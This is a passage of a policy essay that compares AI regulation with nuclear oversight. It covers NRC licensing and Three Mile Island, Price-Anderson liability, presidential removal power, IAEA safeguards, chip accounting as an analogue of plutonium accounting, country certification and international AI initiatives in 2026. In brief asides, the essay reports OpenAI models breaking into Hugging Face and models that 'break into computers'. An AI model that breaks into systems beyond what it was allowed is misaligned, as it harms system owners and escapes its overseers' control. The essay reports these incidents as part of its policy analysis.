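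Other critics thought the plan might be too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported its aims but saw no way to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not game. He asked who would decide whether a report was good enough. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, the cybersecurity executive Pankit Desai objected that Amodei admits the measures of capability are still in development, and that nobody can enforce a threshold without them. Salvador found the same difficulty in writing a certification basis. The objection is strong against the fifth principle, but not against the waiting period or the embedded evaluators, which a government could require now.

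Eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen could find no new law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the new Democratic Congress to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto the result.

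## Nuclear power: the licensing of reactors in the United States

When Senator Lindsey Graham argued for an AI licensing agency in 2023, he pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives that permission and controls both the construction and the use of reactors, so it is the nearest American precedent for licensing the development of an AI model as well as its release.

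### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to build commercial reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold the industry back.

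The two aims conflicted in 1971. Small-scale tests had raised doubts about emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if its normal coolant escapes. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was seeking support for a new type of reactor. According to a longer NRC history, the AEC tried to keep the test results secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It hurriedly issued interim safety requirements, then had to hold 135 days of hearings, which revealed that its own experts disagreed about the requirements.

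Critics said the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a conflict of interest because it both developed and regulated nuclear power. Supporters of nuclear power also wanted a separate regulator, and President Nixon asked Congress for one during the energy crisis of 1973–74, presumably to get plants licensed faster. President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One new agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation and opened in January 1975.

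The NRC inherited the AEC's licensing work and its unsettled arguments about reactor safety. Unlike the AEC's regulatory staff, it had the final word on safety questions. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which investigated the worst American reactor accident, still found traces of the AEC's promotional philosophy among senior NRC officials, so creating a new agency had only partly solved the problem. The separation of regulation from promotion is still an argument against leaving AI safety to CAISI, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

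### How a reactor gets its licence

Under the original procedure, a utility first applied for a construction permit, with a preliminary analysis of the plant's safety. Near the end of construction it needed an operating licence, based on a final analysis. Opponents could demand a hearing at both stages, and the utility might spend billions of dollars on a plant before learning what changes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted. Since 1989 a company has been able to apply for a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction starts. The NRC then checks that the finished plant matches what it approved. The legal test is whether the plant provides "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and detailed technical rules spell out what that requires.

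The NRC still monitors a plant once it is running. At least two of its inspectors work at each site, and the agency can fine an operator or order a shutdown. METR's evaluators at Anthropic have somewhat similar access, but they cannot order the company to do anything.

The companies pay for most of this through fees that are compulsory, like FINRA's. In 2026 the NRC charges $337 per hour of staff time, plus a yearly fee of about $5.6 million for each operating reactor, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

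Reactor designers rely on defence in depth, which means several barriers in case one fails. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a thick steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency cooling protects the fuel, and evacuation plans protect people nearby if everything else fails. As in an aircraft, one event can defeat several safeguards at once. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to check for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups.

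### A small event tree

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often the barriers might fail. They start with a fault and draw a branch for each thing that could go right or wrong afterwards. Suppose a valve sticks open and lets coolant escape about once in 100 years of operation, and emergency cooling then fails to start one time in 1,000. When it does start, the operators mistakenly turn it off one time in 50.

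| What happens after the valve sticks | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling starts and the operators leave it on | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.98 | 0.0098 | No damage |
| Cooling starts and the operators turn it off | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.02 | 0.0002 | Core damage |
| Cooling fails to start | 0.01 × 0.001 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

The two branches that end in core damage add up to 0.00021 a year, or one damaged core in about 4,800 years of operation. A country with 95 such reactors could expect one damaged core roughly every 50 years. If the containment building then failed one time in 100, a large release of radiation would occur about once in 480,000 years of operation.

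An analyst who forgot about the operators would make the plant look 21 times safer than it is. Some experts thought the first big study to use the method had similar omissions and missed many paths to an accident. The study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT led and the NRC published in 1975, concluded that nuclear power was much less risky than fires, dam failures or plane crashes. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

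### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed that it had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators thought the system held too much water. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and about half the core melted.

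The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and very little radiation escaped. The President's Commission cited a projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the about two million people living within 50 miles, so the most likely number of extra deaths was zero. About 144,000 people left the area. The main health effect was severe but short-lived stress.

Other investigators blamed the operators. The commission agreed that they had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible for the conditions in which they worked:

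- **Training.** The simulator on which operators practised could not reproduce what happened that morning.
- **The control room.** More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing separated the important ones from the rest.
- **Ignored warnings.** In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at another plant, Davis-Besse, and its operators had made the same mistake. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer asked for clear instructions to operators 13 months before the accident, but nobody sent any.
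- **Licensing.** The NRC required applicants to analyse single failures, and concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. It did not ask what would happen if two systems failed independently.

The commission also thought the rules had become so long and complicated that companies mistook compliance for safety, as Boeing and the FAA later did with the 737 MAX.

Afterwards the NRC required better training and control rooms, and put more inspectors at the plants. It also set up an office to study incident reports, because it had realised that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and nobody had spread the news.

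### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work around 1980. It accredits training programmes, inspects plants and passes on lessons from incidents, according to the *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Utilities had a strong reason to inspect one another, since a second meltdown anywhere might have turned the public against all of them. INPO works alongside the NRC, which keeps the power to license and punish.

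The safety record of American plants has improved greatly since the mid-1980s. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that significant safety events fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from over 500 a year to about 50. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) compared reactors with their own past records and found that a typical reactor filed 97% fewer incident reports in 2020 than in 1984. Operators write these reports themselves, but they follow standard criteria, and changes in reporting alone are unlikely to explain so large a fall.

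INPO's share of the credit is much harder to determine. Gallier (2020), in *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*, credits it with spurring a rapid rise in the plants' output. Kadak (2008) points instead to the NRC's growing focus on the most important risks, and to deregulation of electricity prices, which made every idle day expensive. The evidence is strongest for deregulation. About half of the country's reactors passed from regulated utilities to independent power producers, and Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. She could compare reactors that were sold with those that were not, but nobody can make a similar comparison for INPO because every plant takes part.

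### The cap on liability

In 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of insurance. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of cover. If the damage is greater, the owners of all large reactors share the rest equally, up to $158 million for each reactor:

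95 reactors × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

The first layer and a possible 5% surcharge bring the total to about $16.3 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims. In return for this limit, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

Claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, but the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion. American rules would cap liability for three reactors at $47.8 billion, and taxpayers or victims would bear the rest. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy, and they are right that owners do not insure against the worst accidents. Removing the cap would not help victims much, though, because few utilities could pay $90 billion before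 going bankrupt.

The shared layer is the more useful idea for AI. It gives every owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, and it provides money that a single company might not have. But it needs many members. Five frontier developers owing $158 million each would provide only $790 million, so their shares would have to be far larger.

### Did the NRC stop nuclear construction?

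Joe Dominguez, the head of Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, calls regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, complains in *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* that only two reactors became operational in nearly 40 years under the previous process.

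Reviews became slower. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to make its own study of each plant's environmental effects. Benson found that construction permits took an average of 14 months before the ruling and 33 months for applications filed after it. For plants under review at the time, the wait for an operating licence rose from 21 months to 46. Delay is expensive for anyone who builds with borrowed money. If a finished plant cost $2 billion and the interest rate is 12%, a year's wait for a licence adds $240 million in interest.

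The slump in reactor orders began before the NRC tightened its rules in response to Three Mile Island. Utilities placed no orders after 1978, the year before the accident. They abandoned many half-built reactors in the 1980s because interest rates were high, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast, and construction had gone far over budget. Some slowed their own licence applications for the same reasons, so the regulator was not always responsible for a long review. The NRC licensed more than 40 reactors for full power in the nine years after August 1980. Two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, got their combined licences in 2012 but did not enter service until 2023 and 2024. Cheap natural gas helped to close about a dozen older reactors, which already had licences.

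Regulation probably added to construction costs, since some new requirements arrived after utilities had settled their designs. Benson's data suggest that slower reviews also had a benefit. Among otherwise similar reactors, a 10% longer review for the operating licence was associated with about 4% fewer later incidents, though he does not claim to have proved that one caused the other. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, warned that a new safety device can interact with the rest of a plant and create a new hazard, so adding requirements does not always make a plant safer. The NRC made nuclear power slower and more expensive to build, but the evidence does not support the claim that it alone stopped construction.

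### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told the NRC to review applications more efficiently. President Trump went further in May 2025 with an order to revise all the NRC's regulations within 18 months, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) explains. It also gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a reactor. These are some of the results:

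- **New designs.** In March 2026 the NRC finished a licensing framework for any type of reactor. The old rules assumed that water cools the reactor, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions.
- **Test data.** Since October, applicants have been able to reuse results from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have tested.
- **Hearings.** Contested hearings must normally end within 18, 12 or six months, depending on how complicated the case is. The rule applies to proceedings announced from 3 December, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
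- **Outside advice.** In November the NRC narrowed the role of its expert committee on reactor safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

The NRC says applicants must meet the same safety standards as before. The greater worry is that it may not have enough experienced staff to apply them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most senior staff were leaving and "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs. With tighter deadlines and fewer experts, the NRC may rush some decisions, as the FDA seems to have done.

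The first of these reforms is the most relevant to AI. Rules written for one kind of reactor were still causing problems decades later, and AI changes much faster than reactors do.

### An AI commission and the president's power to dismiss it

In September 2026, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the White House's review of federal regulations under President Obama, used the NRC as a model for an AI regulator in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026). The commission would probably have five members. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules after weighing costs and benefits, and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein is undecided about whether the commission should license companies and whether they should pay for it, though both are central to how the NRC works. Without licences,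 the commission would be closer to Europe's AI Office.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told the Bucks County Beacon that AI needs an agency like those for nuclear power, aviation and electricity. He wants it to be stronger than the Commerce Department's current AI body and to have real safety standards. The NRC and the FAA can refuse permission on safety grounds, while the federal electricity regulator deals largely with prices and markets.

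Sunstein wants the commission to be independent, so that a president could not dismiss its members over policy. Congress had protected the heads of many agencies in this way since the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1935. For example, a president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In March 2025 President Trump removed two FTC members anyway, saying only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

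On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for President Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission uses executive power when it writes rules, enforces them and decides cases. In the majority's view, the Constitution gives that power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the people who use it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the heads of many other agencies have lost their protection from dismissal too.

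The same day, the court voted five to four to let a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep her post while her case continued. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that the court treated the bank as an exception because American central banks have a long tradition of independence from the president. The law firm notes that the limits of the exception are unclear. An AI commission would almost certainly not qualify, because it would have no such tradition and would write rules and punish companies much as the FTC does.

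When President Trump ordered reforms of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025, the White House said the orders would not remove any of the five commissioners. Three weeks later he dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson.

A president could therefore dismiss AI commissioners for blocking a favoured company's model, or for refusing to block a rival's. A respectable argument for presidential control is that voters can hold a president responsible for a regulator's failures. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, because it doubted that a committee could manage an emergency. But a single administrator can still be protected from dismissal for an unwelcome safety finding.

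Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to remove commissioners only for good cause, though he admits that nobody could enforce the promise. Congress could do more by requiring the commission to publish its tests and reasons, so that a court could overturn a decision the evidence did not support. Congress would also have to write the law carefully. Earlier Supreme Court rulings limited agencies' power to regulate under unclear statutes and to try cases before their own judges, according to Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials*. For instance, if Congress wanted the commission to control models that a company uses only internally, Congress would need to say so. A law that only told the commission to keep AI safe would invite a lawsuit over every important rule.

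## The International Atomic Energy Agency and proposals for an international AI body

An American commission could regulate only companies that develop or sell AI in the United States, but a dangerous model from another country could still do damage in the US. In 2023 several people therefore called for an international body. They usually proposed basing it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna that checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

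### The calls of 2023

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel made one of the earliest proposals in April, a month before Marcus testified in the Senate. In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, they warned of misinformation, cybercrime and newly designed toxins, and called for a neutral, non-profit agency guided jointly by governments, technology companies, academics and non-profits. According to Marcus in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, the agency would look for technical solutions as well as rules, which makes it sound more like a joint research institute than an inspectorate. Altman told Marcus just before the hearing that he liked the idea and then, to Marcus's surprise, said so to the senators.

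Six days later Altman and two colleagues proposed a much stronger body in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. This authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed them. It might also enforce an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year.

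OpenAI suggested that companies first adopt some of the requirements voluntarily and that individual countries then make them law. Both steps have partly happened, since companies now admit outside evaluators and the European Union can restrict a model's sale, but no international authority has been created.

OpenAI wanted to exempt models below the threshold from licences and audits, because it considered the risks of the AI of 2023 similar to those of other internet technologies. But a threshold high enough to cover only superintelligence could have exempted the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The agency would also let each country decide what an AI may say. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, a reply to Marcus and Reuel, warned that governments could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses.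 Leaving decisions about speech to each country answers part of that objection.

On 12 June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He added that only member states could create one, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). IISD reported that in July he also mentioned the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the international panel that assesses climate science to the Security Council as possible models. In 2024 the advisers he appointed recommended a more modest body, "a small AI Office" at the United Nations.

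Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) had also wanted to begin with information. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, they proposed an observatory as a step that countries could agree on at once and would need before any serious regulation.

### What the IAEA does

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Part of its work is still to promote these uses, for example by helping countries treat cancer with radiation and prepare for their first nuclear power plants.

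The agency also writes safety standards for reactors, waste and radiation. Most of them bind a country only if its government adopts them or if the agency is helping it with a project. Licensing a reactor remains a national decision, so the IAEA could not have closed Three Mile Island. The authority OpenAI proposed would be considerably stronger than the IAEA it was modelled on, because it could restrict the deployment of AI systems.

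The IAEA's third job is verification. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must let the agency check all their nuclear material. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France may keep their weapons, and they voluntarily accept inspections at sites they offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

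The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and polices its use, as the Atomic Energy Commission did until Congress split it. The IAEA has a good reason to do both, because countries get help with nuclear technology in return for admitting inspectors. Member states fund the agency through compulsory contributions based mainly on the size of their economies, so an inspected country cannot reward a lenient inspector with more money. The budget is still a weakness. Quartz noted that in 2019 the agency's director general complained of difficulty keeping up with inspections.

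### Accounting for plutonium

Inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for some waste during manufacture. They aim to detect the loss within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon, and within about three months if it is still inside used reactor fuel.

Suppose a country has one large power reactor. A used fuel assembly, a bundle of metal tubes, contains roughly 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, so the loss of two would matter. The country reports how many assemblies it has, and inspectors visit to count them. Between visits, cameras monitor the pool where the assemblies cool. When the operator moves some of them into a steel storage cask, inspectors close the lid with a numbered seal. Nobody can open the cask without breaking the seal, so inspectors do not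 have to count its contents again.

Accounting is harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium, because there are no longer any separate items to count. Inspectors compare the books with measurements:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 592 kg, then:

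500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 592 = 8 kg

Suppose 8 kg of plutonium, or one significant quantity, appears to be missing from a stock of 8,000 kg. If the measurements have an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing plutonium might be in a bomb, stuck in the pipes, or not missing at all. Inspectors therefore compare records with measurements more often, on smaller amounts of material, and rely more on cameras and seals.

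### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They found all the material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

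The agency's accounts were correct but covered only declared material. An AI inspectorate would repeat this failure if it examined the data centres on a company's list but could not look for others.

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that extends a country's basic inspection duties. A country that accepts it must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can detect undeclared enrichment from tiny particles on the cloths. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force, but the agency cannot make the others accept one.

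The agency cannot punish a country that cheats either. Its board of 35 governments can suspend the agency's help and report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and the board reported it to the Council in 1993. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea left the agency in 1994, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

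The United States and China, where nearly all frontier AI developers are based, are permanent members of the UN Security Council and can veto its resolutions. An AI agency that depended on the Council for enforcement could not enforce its rules against either country without that country's consent.

### Could AI chips play the part of plutonium?

OpenAI thought tracking computing power and energy would make an international agency more practical. Advanced AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways. Few companies can make them, inspectors can count them, and a large data centre needs a power supply that is hard to hide. They are also concentrated in a few countries. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China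 about 15%.

An inspectorate could even define a significant quantity of chips. Suppose it wants to detect any secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. One chip then contributes:

(4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips. Inspectors would have to notice if that many were missing from the accounts, or if a country had built that many without reporting them.

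The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics, but a chip threshold would have to be lowered as algorithms improved, just as a compute threshold would. A developer could also stay below the chip threshold by using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long.

Counting chips would not be enough, because inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were calculating, perhaps with the kind of monitoring software that Shavit proposed in 2023. Plutonium is harmless while it is sealed in a cask, but chips in a locked data centre may be used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges than plutonium, since they are equipment for making the dangerous product.

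The comparison fails for the finished model. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner with 8 kg less, but the accounts would still balance after a thief copied the weights, because the owner would still have them all. The thief could then run the model on about a dozen chips, far too few for an inspectorate to track. Controls on chips could help prevent the training of a dangerous model, but once it was trained, its developer would have to protect the weights.

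An AI treaty could not copy the nuclear bargain either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the leading nuclear powers from compulsory inspections, and a similar exemption for the leading AI powers would leave about 90% of the computing power in those supercomputers uninspected. The United States and China would therefore have to accept compulsory inspections of their own companies, though they have never had to accept them for their nuclear weapons.

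### Certifying countries instead of companies

In August 2023 Robert Trager of Oxford University and 11 co-authors, including Reuel, proposed a different design in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating AI, then certify countries that enforced them. It would not certify companies or models, and it would not cover military AI.

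The closest precedent is ICAO, the UN's aviation body, which has 193 member countries. ICAO writes international standards for matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance, but leaves licensing pilots and approving aircraft designs to national authorities like the FAA. Its auditors examine whether each government has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and an independent way to investigate accidents.

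ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its members can refuse airlines access to their airports. The FAA checks for itself whether other countries meet ICAO's standards, and in May 2021 it decided that Mexico did not. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the FAA found that Mexico met the standards again. The airlines lost business because of their government's failings, so they had a reason to press it to improve.

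Trager and his co-authors propose creating similar pressure through trade. Suppose a country requires safety tests for frontier models but employs only three people to check the results. The organisation's auditors would refuse it a certificate. Certified countries would then ban imports of its AI and of goods made with it, and might also stop selling it advanced chips. The country's companies would lose most of their foreign customers until the government hired enough staff. A country might have to apply these bans to earn a certificate, so each newly certified country would add to the pressure on those without one.

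This design avoids two weaknesses of the IAEA. International inspectors would not need to enter a company's laboratory and see its secrets, something governments would be reluctant to allow. Enforcement would not require a Security Council vote, because each certified country could act through its own customs rules. A few countries with large markets could begin without waiting for the rest.

The import ban would be difficult to enforce, however. Officials can find out which country registered an aircraft when it lands, but they couldn't tell by inspecting a program or a car whether an uncertified model had helped to make it. Officials could stop direct sales of an AI service much more easily than imports of goods that AI had helped to make.

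The threat of losing market access also works best on countries that would lose more than the countries excluding them. The FAA could restrict Mexican airlines with little disruption to Americans. If the United States failed its audit, European countries would have to give up most of the AI they use, so they would probably find a reason to grant the certificate. The scheme could therefore raise standards in countries that want to attract AI companies with lax rules, but it would affect the two countries that lead the field much less. An audit of a government can also miss a bad decision by a competent regulator. ICAO's audits of the United States did not prevent the FAA from approving the Boeing 737 MAX.

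### International efforts in 2026

Governments have created neither an AI inspectorate nor a system for certifying countries. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for agreed "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. Gizmodo reported that they wanted a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. With less than a month left, governments have reached no such agreement.

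Norway and Finland came closest to giving official support to an AI version of the IAEA. On 21 September 2026 they launched a statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which carried the names of 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and the European Commission. The leaders called for compulsory testing before deployment and asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

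The statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The United States and China did not sign it. By late November the number of countries had risen to 32, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement would take years, while Europe and the United States could use existing laws now against companies whose models break into computers. He is right that an agreement would take years, and governments need not wait for one to enforce those laws. But existing laws offer little protection from a developer whose own government chooses not to enforce them.

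The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, includes companies as well as countries. Its signatories promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). The Next Web reported that the promise of outside testing applies only "where appropriate", and that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed at the launch, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

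According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Macron said later that month that 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, and that accepting its principles should be a condition of market access. This resembles the trade pressure in the Trager proposal, but without auditors. If a signature were enough to enter the market, a company could sign without changing its practices.

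China has gone furthest in creating an actual organisation. On 16 July representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It now has 38 founding members. In November, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China was the first to ratify the agreement. China wants the organisation to focus on practical cooperation with developing countries. No G7 or EU country signed in July, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

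The Russian analyst Сытник examined the terms of the WAICO agreement in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Each member has one vote, and the council can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The organisation covers only civilian AI. It plans to help coordinate technical standards but has no permanent body of independent experts, and the agreement does not limit any one donor's share of its funding. WAICO therefore resembles the promotional side of the IAEA much more than its inspectorate.

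Countries may also have to choose between Chinese and American-led groups. Сытник writes that the US government has drafted a warning that members of China's system could lose their place in Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Kazakhstan belongs to both. This policy could make access to advanced chips depend on a country's political loyalty, whereas Trager and his co-authors wanted it to depend on how well the country regulates AI.

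All 193 members of the United Nations could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, where a panel of 40 experts presented a report on the science. The panel's leaders left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments prioritised building countries' ability to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. Like the IAEA, a new agency would probably have to offer developing countries more than inspections.

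On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). National regulators did most of that work in all three fields.

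The framework would be much weaker than the agency Guterres favoured in 2023. He wants compatible national rules rather than a single worldwide set, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. His technology envoy said the framework would not be a treaty or a regulation. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly committed to it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

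The two governments announced their own dialogue on AI on 26 September. Cold War history gives some reason to take such talks seriously. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China may likewise both want to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. But the treaty did not require either superpower to open its weapons programme to inspectors, and an AI agreement would be of little use unless American and Chinese developers had to accept inspection.
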